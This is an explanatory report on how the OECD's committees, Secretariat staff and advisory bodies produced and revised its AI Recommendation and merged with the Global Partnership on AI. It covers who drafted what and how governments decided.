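# The OECD committees, staff and advisory bodies behind its work on artificial intelligence

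## How the OECD is organised for AI work and who holds the staff posts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It has 38 member countries, according to JIPDEC (2023), a Japanese institute for the digital economy. They use it to exchange information, carry out joint studies and agree on common policy standards. Its committee for digital policy has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016. In May 2019 the members adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Recommendation), which contains the OECD AI Principles. The Recommendation is a legal instrument that is not binding, but members expect one another to follow it. According to a note by the OECD's Secretary-General (OECD, 2024), it was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and had 46 adherents, more than the organisation has members.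 The G20 based its own AI principles on the Recommendation.

Officials from member governments make the decisions about the OECD's AI work, but they meet only a few times a year. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, writes the papers put to those officials for decision, and between meetings it runs the databases and the expert groups. Bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers advise both the officials and the Secretariat. The rules behind this arrangement are much older than the AI work.

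### The Council and the Secretary-General

Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty in Paris on 14 December 1960. Under that treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), all acts of the organisation derive from the Council, its governing body, in which every member has a seat. The Council meets in sessions of ministers or of "Permanent Representatives", the ambassadors whom members post to the OECD.

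The Council can adopt binding Decisions and non-binding Recommendations. Both need the mutual agreement of all members, and each member has one vote, so a single government can block a text. If a government abstains instead, the text still passes but applies only to the other members. A Decision binds a country only after that country has completed its own constitutional procedures.

On paper, a Recommendation on AI is no easier to pass than a binding Decision, because any single government can hold up a sentence in it. But a government commits to less by agreeing to a Recommendation, since it isn't binding.

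The Council appoints the Secretary-General for five years. Angel Gurría held the post when the Council adopted the AI Recommendation, and Mathias Cormann succeeded him in 2021. The Secretary-General chairs the Council when ambassadors meet, while a chair whom the Council designates each year presides when ministers meet. He may submit proposals to the Council or to any other OECD body, and he appoints the staff within plans that the Council approves. Under Article 11 of the Convention, he and the staff "shall neither seek nor receive instructions" from any government or outside authority.

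The 2024 note illustrates the Secretary-General's power to propose. It set out a strategy for the OECD's digital work, with AI among the core priorities. Ambassadors commented on it in February and March 2024, the digital committee discussed it in early April, and the version of 12 April was the fourth revision. It ended with the exact wording of the conclusion that the Secretary-General invited the Council to adopt, so governments had the final decision on a text that someone else had drafted.

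### The committee and its three names

The Council may set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. In January 2026, the OECD's online guide to its bodies listed more than forty committees, boards and similar groups, on subjects from steel to school testing. One of them, the Digital Policy Committee (DPC), has the main responsibility for AI policy.

This committee has changed its name more than once, so it can easily look like several different bodies in older documents. A Council resolution of 1 April 1982 created it as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy (ICCP). It became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) in 2014, according to the OECD's *In-depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), a review written for the Council. The OECD terms of reference for its AI experts give only the year, 2024, for the change to its present name.

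The committee's name changed between early December 2023 and late March 2024, most likely at the turn of the year. The evidence comes from the official agenda of its April 2024 session, which Camacho Castillo (2024), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator and a vice-chair of the committee, attached to a report for colleagues at home. The agenda, dated 27 March 2024, uses the new name throughout. It lists the record of the previous session, held on 4 and 5 December 2023, under a CDEP code, while papers numbered in 2024 have DPC codes.

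Five working parties do the committee's more specialised work. The OECD's *Participation Plan* for the committee lists them as AI governance, connectivity, data governance and privacy, digital economics and measurement, and digital security. The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which dates from 2022, directs the committee's AI programme. It brings together national officials who are mostly responsible for AI policy at home.

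Some countries outside the OECD also attend. The plan lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Russia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand as regular Participants. The Council suspended Russia's participation on 8 March 2022. It has also invited China, India and Indonesia to become Participants, but none had accepted at the time of the plan, so they could attend only the meetings or agenda items to which the committee invited them. Candidates for membership may join most discussions but take no part in decisions.

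### Delegates decide and the Secretariat drafts

The April 2024 session shows unusually clearly how the two groups divide the work, because Camacho Castillo's report covers what the delegates did and the attached agenda sets out what the Secretariat asked of them.

In January, delegates ranked possible topics for the 2025–26 programme of work. The Secretariat turned the ranking into a draft programme and budget, which the committee discussed in April. Delegates were then to endorse a revised version by written procedure, without a meeting, before it went to the OECD's Budget Committee for approval. Governments therefore choose among topics and control the money, while the staff draft a programme that governments can accept.

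Individual reports follow a similar path. The Secretariat presented a second revision of a report on human rights in the digital age, which incorporated delegates' comments, including written ones from the Mexican regulator. The committee approved the report and declassified it, the OECD's term for clearing an internal document for publication. Other work went less smoothly. When the staff presented a project on age checks for online services, members asked them to address children's privacy and autonomy as well. After a discussion of online safety, the Secretariat had to write a project proposal for members to comment on.

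The staff could not settle other questions by redrafting. In a closed session on 3 April, members disagreed over how closely the OECD should work with China on digital matters, including AI, and agreed only to keep the subject under review. The committee also agreed to send the Council proposed changes to the AI Recommendation, because only the Council can amend its own instruments.

The imprints of finished papers show the same division of labour. For example, the digital committee and the committee on industry approved and declassified their paper OECD (2025) on 20 November 2025, and the Secretariat prepared it for publication.

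How much control delegates have in practice depends on who attends. The 2021 evaluation, which covered 2009 to 2020, was favourable on the whole, rating the committee's relevance "high" and its functioning "highly satisfactory". But it found that fewer delegates were travelling from their capitals to the committee and several of its working parties than in the three years before the review period, and its first recommendation was that the committee find out why. Several delegates, including members of the Bureau (the chair and vice-chairs who steer the committee between sessions), were finding it harder to keep track of all the committee's joint projects with other committees. The evaluators did not conclude that staff had filled the gap, but a committee that met twice a year with fewer specialists present probably relied more on the people who wrote its papers.

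### The directorate and its senior staff

The OECD's AI staff work in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI Directorate), one of the Secretariat's large departments. Andrew Wyckoff was its Director when the OECD wrote the AI Recommendation. Jerry Sheehan, the current Director, joined in 2023. According to the OECD biography, Sheehan came from the US National Library of Medicine, where he was deputy director for policy, and had served twice in the White House science office. He had also been a senior economist at the OECD from 2000 to 2006 and had chaired one of its working parties on innovation.

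The STI Director manages the staff and also speaks for the OECD on digital matters. When the United Nations invited the OECD Secretary-General to contribute to a twenty-year review of its information-society summit, the reply of 18 December 2024 went out on the Director's letterhead.

Audrey Plonk is the Deputy Director responsible for digital policy, which covers data, AI, online safety and security, and connectivity. According to the OECD's *Audrey Plonk* biography, she worked in the directorate in 2007 on malicious software and the protection of critical infrastructure, then spent more than ten years at the chipmaker Intel, where she led a global team of policy specialists. She returned to head the Digital Economy Policy Division from 2019 to 2023, overseeing the staff work for two committees and six working parties on digital and consumer policy.

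AI began as a small part of the Digital Economy Policy Division. In December 2022, an OECD speaker biography described Karine Perset as head of the division's AI Unit. By late 2024 the unit had become a separate division, Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies (the AI division), and the OECD introduced Perset as its acting head at a summit in Serbia. The new division had a wider remit than the old unit, including work on technologies such as quantum computing.

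Perset, who is Franco-American, has been involved in the AI work longer than anyone else in this account. She started as counsellor to the STI Directors, then left to advise the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments give their views to ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. After returning to the OECD, she ran the AI unit, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory (the organisation's public website of AI data and policies) and its network of outside experts. The newest profile, the OECD's *Karine Perset*, current in November 2026, lists her as deputy head of the division.

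Sara Rendtorff-Smith has been head since January 2026, so articles and conference programmes that still give Perset as head are out of date. She came from outside the organisation, and more from diplomacy than from technology policy. The OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* profile lists her previous post as chief adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations in New York. Before that she led applied research on AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and earlier she held United Nations posts in countries such as Mali and South Sudan.

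Rendtorff-Smith oversees the Observatory, the expert network, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, an initiative that joined forces with the OECD in 2024) and a forum on emerging technologies, according to her OECD speaker biography for a 2026 event. Perset's profile lists the same four responsibilities, so it is hard to tell from the outside how the two share the work.

The OECD's *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud* profile describes the head of the Emerging Digital Technologies Unit. She joined in August 2020 to run GPAI's secretariat and began setting up the technology forum in 2023. She had previously led digital policy at the International Chamber of Commerce, a global business association. She and Plonk both came from the business side of the policy debate, while Sheehan and Rendtorff-Smith came from governments. The Convention bars all four from taking outside instructions while in post, but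 it cannot remove the habits of mind they bring from earlier jobs.

### What the AI staff do

Much of the staff's work is drafting for the committee and the working party, but they also run services for the public. The largest, the Observatory, held more than 1,000 national AI strategies and policies from 70 jurisdictions in April 2024, according to the Secretary-General, as well as a catalogue of nearly 600 tools and metrics for trustworthy AI and a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Recent publications listed under the OECD's *Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO)* include a common framework for reporting AI incidents and a trial set of indicators that compare AI systems with human abilities. The list also includes work for the G7, the group of large advanced economies, on a voluntary scheme under which developers of advanced AI report how they manage risks.

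The staff also convene the OECD.AI Network of Experts, which had more than 350 members in 2024 according to the OECD. The Secretariat has more discretion here than it does with delegates. Governments and the advisory bodies nominate most of the experts, but under the terms of reference the Secretariat nominates the co-chairs of each group, in consultation with member countries. It also prepares the meetings with the co-chairs and, with their approval, may invite further experts to fill gaps. The groups aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against a text, but can settle for "rough" consensus, in which a broad majority agrees. If they reach neither, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided that the report describes the disagreement neutrally and factually.

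The expert groups cannot bypass the governments. They are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name, and their advice reaches the work programme through the working party. But the staff have a large say in which experts are heard and how their advice is written up.

Parts of the OECD outside the AI division also work on AI. The directorates for education, for employment, and for science and technology share a programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills (AI-WIPS). The OECD launched a series of AI papers in September 2023, and by April 2024 various committees and directorates had contributed nine publications to it. To coordinate such work, the 2024 strategy provided for a task force of directors on digital transformation, chaired by the Secretary-General and supported by the STI Directorate.

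### Staff numbers and money

The OECD's public biographies, committee papers and Council documents on this work give neither a headcount nor a budget for the AI division, but they do show how funding works. Under Article 20 of the Convention, the Secretary-General presents an annual budget to the Council for approval, and the members share the general expenses according to a scale set by the Council. The Council may finance other spending on any basis it chooses, which allows a single government to pay for work it particularly wants.

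The documented example of funding from a member country is AI-WIPS, a programme supported by Germany whose second phase was to run until 2025. The Secretary-General's note gives neither the amount of that support nor a total for the OECD's AI work. In it, the Secretary-General warned that some of the strategy's ambitions "would require additional resources" and asked the directors' task force, among other tasks, to take stock of digital projects across the organisation and their funding. This suggests, but does not prove, that even the leadership lacked a single up-to-date account of what the OECD was spending in this field.

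The OECD does not pay the members of its expert groups for their time and does not normally cover their travel. The terms of reference set a minimum commitment of roughly two and a half hours a month. If all 350 experts gave only that, they would contribute about 875 hours a month, or the working time of five or six full-time staff. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since co-chairs are asked for three to five hours and some members surely do less than the minimum.

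## How the 2019 AI Recommendation was written

Ministers adopted the AI Recommendation a year after the digital committee decided to ask experts for advice. The OECD had prepared by holding a foresight forum on AI in November 2016 and a conference in October 2017. Two staff members, Perset and Nishigata (2018), summarised the findings in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a network of parliamentarians. They wrote that AI was changing economies faster and more deeply than expected, and that governments needed to move fast as well.

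In May 2018 the committee, then called the CDEP, agreed to form a group of experts to scope principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI". According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee was already aiming for a draft Council Recommendation during 2019. The choice of instrument may not have been fully settled, because in October 2018 Perset and Nishigata still put a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI". The staff were also writing an analytical report on AI in society and planning the Observatory.

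### Four meetings in five months

The expert group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a news item from the trade unions' advisory body. It met in Paris again in November. In January 2019 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted the third meeting, next to its own congress on AI policy. The fourth took place in February in Dubai, during the World Government Summit. In the agenda entry, the World Government Summit's *Last meeting of AIGO*, the organisers still described the principles as ones that "could be adopted in 2019". (The group used the acronym that now belongs to the permanent working party.)

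The text then went to governments. The committee drafted a Recommendation from the group's final paper and consulted other interested OECD bodies. At a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, it approved the final draft and agreed to send it to the Council. This was only about a month after Dubai, which is very quick for a text that any member could block. The membership of the expert group helps to explain the speed.

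### Who sat in the expert group

The OECD list of participants has 55 members. Government delegations and the advisory bodies nominated most of them, and the Secretariat invited the rest.

| Nominated or invited by | Members | Where some of them worked |
|---|---|---|
| 23 countries | 31 | Ministries, regulators, universities |
| European Commission | 2 | European Commission |
| Business at OECD (BIAC) | 4 | IBM, Microsoft |
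| Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) | 2 | TUAC's own staff, UNI Global Union |
| Civil-society council (CSISAC) | 2 | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) | 1 | IEEE, an engineers' association |
| Secretariat (invited experts) | 13 | OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT, Harvard |

Wonki Min, a vice-minister in South Korea's science ministry, chaired both the expert group that wrote the proposal and the digital committee, whose delegates negotiated it.

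Governments and the European Commission had 33 of the 55 seats (60%). Many governments therefore had someone in the group from the start, and they had probably settled many of their objections to the draft by March. At least six of their nominees were not officials but worked at universities or research institutes, including both of Japan's members and the single members from Canada, New Zealand and Slovenia.

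Having someone in the group gave a country influence over the proposal, but only twenty of the OECD's 36 members at the time did. Italy, Spain and Norway were among the sixteen that had nobody. The group also included people from three countries outside the OECD, namely Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of those three signed up to the Recommendation in May 2019, and none of the six non-members that did sign had anyone in the group.

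The staff had the most say in choosing the invited experts, who made up almost a quarter of the group. They included Jack Clark, the policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding, who co-led the ethics unit at DeepMind. Both organisations develop advanced AI systems. Three others came from technology companies or a corporate laboratory. With BIAC's four members, the group had nine people from the industry side and two from trade unions. The other invited experts came mostly from universities and public research, with one from the United Nations agency UNESCO and two from non-profit groups. MIT, which hosted the third meeting, had two of these seats, and the United Arab Emirates, which hosted the fourth, sent one of its AI minister's advisers.

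### What counts as an AI system, and who is responsible for it

Two subgroups worked on questions that the principles depended on. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications commissioner, and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of Inria, the French computer-science institute, moderated the one on the lifecycle of an AI system. Eight other specialists helped the subgroups, including the chair of the AI committee at ISO, the international standards body.

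Comparing an early description of AI with the adopted one shows why the first question needed a subgroup. In October 2018 Perset and Nishigata described AI as giving systems "cognitive functions" that let them act appropriately and with foresight. A regulator would struggle to test a product against that description, because it would first have to decide what counts as cognition or foresight. The Recommendation instead defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. This definition depended on what a system produces, not how intelligent it is, and it named no technique, so it could cover old rule-based software as well as machine learning. It did not mention generated text or images, and the Council has since revised it.

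The 2019 text divides the AI system lifecycle into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The phases need not follow a strict order, and an operator may retire the system at any time during the last one. The lifecycle determines who has duties under the Recommendation, because the principle on accountability applies to "AI actors", defined as those who play an active role in the lifecycle. A bank that buys and runs a credit-scoring system is therefore an AI actor, even if it wrote none of the code. A customer whom the system turns down is a "stakeholder", a wider term that includes everyone affected by AI systems.

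The group published its work as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019). According to the OECD summary of that paper, the work as a whole "informed" the draft Recommendation, and its two particular products were a common understanding of an AI system and the framework for the lifecycle. Both are in the adopted text, so they are the contribution that can most safely be credited to the experts.

### From the experts' proposal to the adopted text

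Early in the process, the staff expected the principles to have three parts. Perset and Nishigata planned general principles, such as transparency and accountability; operational principles for designing, developing and running AI; and principles for government policy on matters such as innovation and access to data. TUAC described the same three parts after the first meeting.

The adopted text has only two. The first contains five principles for everyone involved with AI:

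- AI should benefit people and the planet, and reduce inequalities.
- Those who develop or run it should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People should be able to find out when they are dealing with AI, and to understand and challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust and safe for as long as they are in use.
- Those who develop or run them should be accountable for how they work.

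The second section of the Recommendation advises governments to invest in AI research and development, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape a policy environment that enables it, prepare people for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally.

The operational part seems to have moved into the first section. Under the principle on robustness, for example, AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every phase of the lifecycle. The experts, rather than the committee, probably made this change before governments took over. In *Remarks by Angel Gurría*, a speech given in Barcelona on 25 February 2019, Gurría (2019) said that the group had just agreed in Dubai on a set of "proposed values and policies". This matches the two parts of the final text, though one line in a speech is thin evidence.

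The committee's own contribution is clearest in the parts that place the Recommendation among other OECD instruments. The preamble links it to eight earlier ones, on subjects including privacy, cryptography and the conduct of multinational companies. The Council instructed the committee to monitor implementation and report back after five years, write practical guidance, and provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy. Countries outside the OECD may adhere to the Recommendation. An expert group could suggest such provisions, but only governments could issue the instructions and agree to the follow-up.

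It is not known who wrote much of the wording between these two layers. Four of the five principles have qualifications about the context and the "state of art". Governments "should consider" public investment in research, which is weaker than "should invest". Delegates may well have added such phrases in March, since they are common in texts that need everyone's consent. But governments had nominated most of the expert group's members, so the group had reason to write cautiously too. Two of the invited experts worked at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) says only that the OECD reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the Principles.

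One demand from civil society did not make it into the Recommendation. Marc Rotenberg, who led the Electronic Privacy Information Center and represented civil society in the group, addressed a strategy meeting at the OECD on 19 November 2018. In *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, Rotenberg (2018) explained that civil-society groups wanted "red lines" that no promised benefit could justify crossing. He thought the most important was a ban on "unitary scoring" by governments, meaning a single score for each person of the kind that critics feared in China's social credit system. Another of the groups' guidelines would have required operators to shut down systems that humans could no longer control.

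The 2019 text contains neither. Under it, AI actors should respect privacy, non-discrimination and human autonomy, and "capacity for human determination" is given as an example of a safeguard. All its principles set out what people should do or protect, and none rules out a use of AI altogether. The public record does not show whether the ban was dropped in the expert group or in the committee. Either way, a single unwilling government could have kept it out of the final text.

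### Adoption in May 2019

The Council met at ministerial level in Paris on 22 and 23 May 2019, chaired by Slovakia, and adopted the Recommendation on the first day. All 36 members signed up to it, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the press release, OECD (2019). The European Commission also backed the principles. The press release cited the OECD's privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws, to explain why a text without legal force was worth having. Rotenberg had called the same guidelines the most enduring example of what the organisation could do.

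In 2019, all OECD members agreed on AI while they were divided on several other subjects. In the OECD's *Statement of the MCM 2019 Chair* (2019), the chair separated points on which all members agreed from those supported only by "a prevailing number" of them. AI was in the first group, with taxation and competition. Climate change, trade and the future of work were in the second, and members could not agree on a paragraph about the Paris climate agreement. The Recommendation's broad and qualified wording surely helped, since no member had to give up an existing policy.

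The approach had been a success, according to the OECD terms of reference, so in July 2019 the committee agreed to continue it by creating the OECD.AI Network of Experts. The network first met in early 2020. Adam Murray of the US State Department, a member of the 2018 group, chaired it. Kurose presented the work on the lifecycle to the new network at one meeting, according to the OECD record.

### Angel Gurría's part

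The papers and speeches of Gurría, Secretary-General from 2006 to 2021, show him as the Recommendation's advocate much more than its author.

In *Strategic Orientations of the Secretary-General* (2018), written for the OECD ministerial meeting of 30 and 31 May 2018, Gurría proposed that the OECD set standards faster in areas of rapid technological change. The committee decided to form the expert group that same month. Gurría's proposal concerned new technologies in general rather than AI in particular, and he promised to consult members on it before going further. The committee's decision suited his agenda, but the paper does not show that he prompted it. The same paper described the Secretariat as the source of research and the committees as the "reality check and quality control".

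Gurría often presented the AI work as part of Going Digital, a project on how digital technology was changing economies and societies. Ministers had launched it in Cancún in 2016, as Gurría recalled when opening a summit on the project in Paris on 11 March 2019. Work began in 2017 across ten directorates and more than fourteen committees. In a later OECD publication, Attrey counted the AI Principles among the key achievements of the project's second phase. That is generous to the second phase, because the experts had already finished their proposal by May 2019, when ministers were still welcoming the results of the first phase and looking forward to the second. The digital committee had started the work on the principles, and Going Digital gave them an audience and a place in a larger programme.

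Gurría began supporting the work publicly before governments had agreed on anything. In his Barcelona speech, less than three weeks before the committee's special meeting, he called the experts' agreement "an immense achievement" and hoped that governments would adopt guidelines by the middle of the year. Delegates who wanted more time would now have had to explain a delay that the head of the organisation had publicly argued against. This pressure was modest, and no document shows that it changed a vote or the Recommendation's wording.

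Delegates took the formal steps. The committee decided to form the group, approved the draft and sent it to the Council, which adopted it "on the proposal of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy". Secretary-General Gurría could have put a text to the Council himself, but the committee proposed this one. Ministers restated at the same meeting that the Council decides, when they recognised the Secretary-General's role in proposing initiatives for "further consideration and decision by the Council".

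Gurría's role grew after the Recommendation was adopted, as he kept presenting it as the text to use. In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles drawn from it, which extended its reach to large countries that had not signed it, such as China and India. The leaders made that decision, and the host, Japan, had had two members in the expert group. Gurría spoke to the leaders in Osaka and welcomed their endorsement, according to the OECD Observer (2019), the organisation's magazine. He promoted the principles again that September in a lecture at the London Business School, which he adapted as an editorial (Gurria, 2019). The Michael Dukakis Institute reported that he also promoted them to G20 digital ministers in 2020.

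### How the OECD judged the committee

The Council's evaluation of the digital committee covered 2009 to 2020, which includes the whole period when the Recommendation was developed. The evaluators took their figures from the OECD's Programme Implementation Reports, the organisation's own reporting on its work programme, and also interviewed policymakers. The OECD summary gives four ratings, three on a nine-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and one on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent".

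| What the evaluators rated | Rating | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | High | 7th of 9 |
| Effectiveness | Medium to high | 6th of 9 |
| Quality of products | High to very high | 8th of 9 |
| Functioning | Highly satisfactory | 4th of 5 |

Business, unions and civil society took part when the committee developed the AI Recommendation, and this process was singled out as a "Good Practice" that other committees could learn from.

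Effectiveness received the lowest of the three marks on the nine-step scale. The implementation data showed only a moderate direct impact on policy, but the policymakers the evaluators interviewed were more favourable. They credited the committee with spotting new issues early, often before their own governments and other international organisations did.

Both findings could be right. The data concern direct impact over twelve years and cover everything the committee produced, from broadband to privacy. The AI Recommendation existed for only the last nineteen months of that period. A measure of direct impact could also easily miss the indirect ways such a text tends to work, for instance when a ministry borrows its definitions for a national strategy. But the interviewees may overstate the committee's influence, since people who deal with it regularly have reasons to think the time well spent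 and can't easily say what their government would have done without its reports. Neither the moderate score nor the praise is therefore strong evidence about whether the Recommendation changed national policy.

The OECD was also evaluating itself. The evaluation went to the Council, whose member governments also send delegates to the committee. The G20's use of the text is the strongest evidence in the committee's favour because it does not depend on the evaluators' judgement.

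TUAC's views provide a partial check from outside the Secretariat. The evaluators reported that TUAC, BIAC and the civil-society council were all satisfied with their part in the committee's work. Yet TUAC's *Outcomes of the OECD's Going Digital first phase* describes that project's data as rich but its policy recommendations as too weak to restrain disruptive business models. The criticism concerned Going Digital, not the AI Recommendation, but it shows that an advisory body can be satisfied with its access and still object to the result.

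The evaluators' main worry was that fewer delegates were travelling from capitals. Nearly all the government nominees on the expert group's list, however, held posts at home, in ministries, agencies or universities, and only a few were diplomats posted abroad. For five months, the group brought in the kind of specialist the committee was seeing less often. This may be part of the reason the process worked so well and the committee quickly made the arrangement permanent.

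## The permanent working party and its merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The network of experts that grew out of the 2018 group could only advise the OECD. One of its groups began studying national AI policies in February 2020, and in June 2021 it published a report on how far countries had put the AI Principles into practice. In March 2022 the digital committee turned this group into an official OECD body, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO).

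The OECD terms of reference for its experts give two purposes for the change: to examine AI policy issues and trends, and to give the remaining expert groups a channel into the OECD's programme. A further reason was probably that officials are more likely to act on a comparison of their AI policies if they have agreed to it themselves. Under the same terms, experts are asked to set aside the interests of whoever nominated them, which makes for frank discussion but means that no government has to stand behind the result, whereas delegates to a working party represent their governments.

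### The mandate, the chair and the Bureau

The working party's main priority is to help governments carry out the AI Principles, according to the OECD page on its mandate. It oversees the Observatory's measurement work, foresight on AI and related technologies, and studies of how countries design, run and evaluate their AI policies. It also develops guidance and reaches out to countries outside the OECD. Its more specific topics include natural language technologies and AI sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Its mandate allows it to support standards that the Council has adopted, but not to adopt standards itself.

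OECD members and the committee's partner countries nominate the delegates. The European Commission and the four advisory bodies also take part. The working party can also write for outside audiences. When a United Nations advisory body asked for comments on its interim report on governing AI, AIGO and its Secretariat prepared the reply (OECD, 2024).

Juraj Čorba of Slovakia chaired the working party in 2024. According to the OECD's *Juraj Čorba* profile, he is a lawyer and a senior expert at Slovakia's informatisation ministry. He led his country's expert-level negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Yoichi Iida, formerly of Japan's communications ministry, chaired the digital committee in 2022. He still chaired it after it took its present name, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the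 Discussion*. It is unclear whether either man still holds his post in late 2026.

The working party's Bureau had fourteen members in June 2024, according to the concept note for the GPAI merger (GPAI, 2024). They were Slovakia, Canada, Colombia, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Slovenia, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. All thirteen countries belonged to the OECD.

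### A new definition and a revised Recommendation

The 2019 definition of an AI system did not mention generating text or images, which millions of people were using AI to do by 2023. Its reference to objectives set by humans was also a poor fit for systems that learn unstated goals from data.

On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced its definition of an AI system. Under the current OECD text, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and the text no longer requires that humans set them. Systems may also differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words, so companies in Europe now have legal duties that depend on a definition first agreed in a non-binding text.

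A wider revision followed six months later. The committee's five-year report to ministers, OECD (2024), assessed whether the Recommendation was still relevant. It included adherents' views on the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI and proposed a simpler description of the AI system lifecycle. The Digital Policy Committee then proposed the revised Recommendation, and ministers adopted it on 3 May 2024.

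Governments had settled the wording before the ministers met. By 19 April, soon after the committee's spring session, the European Commission had sent the revised text to EU governments and said it intended to declare the EU's adherence, according to the Council of the EU's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Given its mandate, the working party probably negotiated the details, but the committee made the formal proposal.

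The changes made the principles more specific:

- **Misinformation.** Respect for human rights now includes dealing with false information that AI amplifies, while protecting freedom of expression, according to the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
- **Misuse.** Safeguards should cover intentional and unintentional misuse, as well as uses outside a system's intended purpose. The example of a safeguard changed from "human determination" to "human agency and oversight".
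- **Shutting systems down.** Where appropriate, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.
- **Lifecycle.** Seven phases replaced the earlier four, and retiring a system became a phase of its own.

The provision on shutting systems down partly meets a request civil-society groups made in 2018, but the revised text still lacks the ban they wanted on government scoring of citizens. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, the revision also strengthened the passages on privacy and intellectual property, and the text had 47 adherents, including the EU.

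### Why GPAI joined the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India and Singapore, which are outside the OECD. It had its own ministerial council and rules, which the council last revised in Tokyo in November 2022, as GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) records. But its secretariat was at the OECD, under an agreement between the OECD, Canada and France. The OECD therefore housed two groups of staff working on much the same subject for two sets of governments, many of them the same.

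The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried that year to negotiate a new one but failed, so they extended the old one to 30 June 2024. Eighteen interested members formed a working group, which met five times between January and May. On 7 March, the group put two options to GPAI's Executive Council: keep the existing structure with a secretariat elsewhere, or create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name.

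The Executive Council chose the joint partnership that day. It asked for a design that kept GPAI's identity and brand, included countries fairly, served the members and gave experts a role. The concept note's case for the merger is mostly about efficiency, since one secretariat would cost less than two. Timing must have mattered too, because less than four months of hosting remained and members who preferred independence would have had to find a new host, staff and money very quickly.

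GPAI's existing staff, who already worked at the OECD, wrote the detailed plan at the members' request. Members negotiated over it until the last week. One member, not named in the concept note, had clarifications added on equal treatment and budget control. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object in writing, with silence counting as consent. GPAI and the OECD announced the partnership in New Delhi, where India hosted a summit on 3 and 4 July 2024.

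### Who decides in the merged partnership

The partnership has four parts. Its ministerial body is also called a council, but it is separate from the OECD Council.

| Part of GPAI | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI Council | Ministers from all members | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | Delegates from all members | Decides on the work programme, budget, new members and reports |
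| Steering Group | Some member countries, the EU, stakeholders and experts | Prepares proposals but takes no decisions |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists | Advises and works on projects |

The Plenary meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a report or an application to join. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community attend as observers, as do the co-chairs of the expert groups and three publicly funded AI centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. Observers can speak but not decide. In the Steering Group, which was designed to meet about once a month, they can also propose projects and agenda items alongside governments.

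For each report, the Secretariat first drafts an outline with the relevant experts. The Steering Group comments on the outline, followed by the Plenary. The Secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts and submits it to the Plenary, which may ask for changes or approve and declassify it. The finished report is published with both the GPAI and OECD logos.

Experts who want to work outside this programme can publish under a related brand with a different logo. Members have three weeks to comment on such a project, and its funding must come from outside the partnership's budget. This preserves some of the freedom that experts had in the old GPAI.

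### What equal footing means for countries outside the OECD

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The 46 countries are the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, so some reports from that month, such as Digital Today's, still give the number as 44.

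A new member must adhere to the AI Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. It also pays EUR 20,000 a year, 63% less than the EUR 54,000 contribution to GPAI's old secretariat. OECD members pay no separate fee because they already finance the OECD's AI programme through its core budget. If the eight other countries all pay the standard amount, they contribute EUR 160,000 a year in total, which would pay for little more than one or two members of staff.

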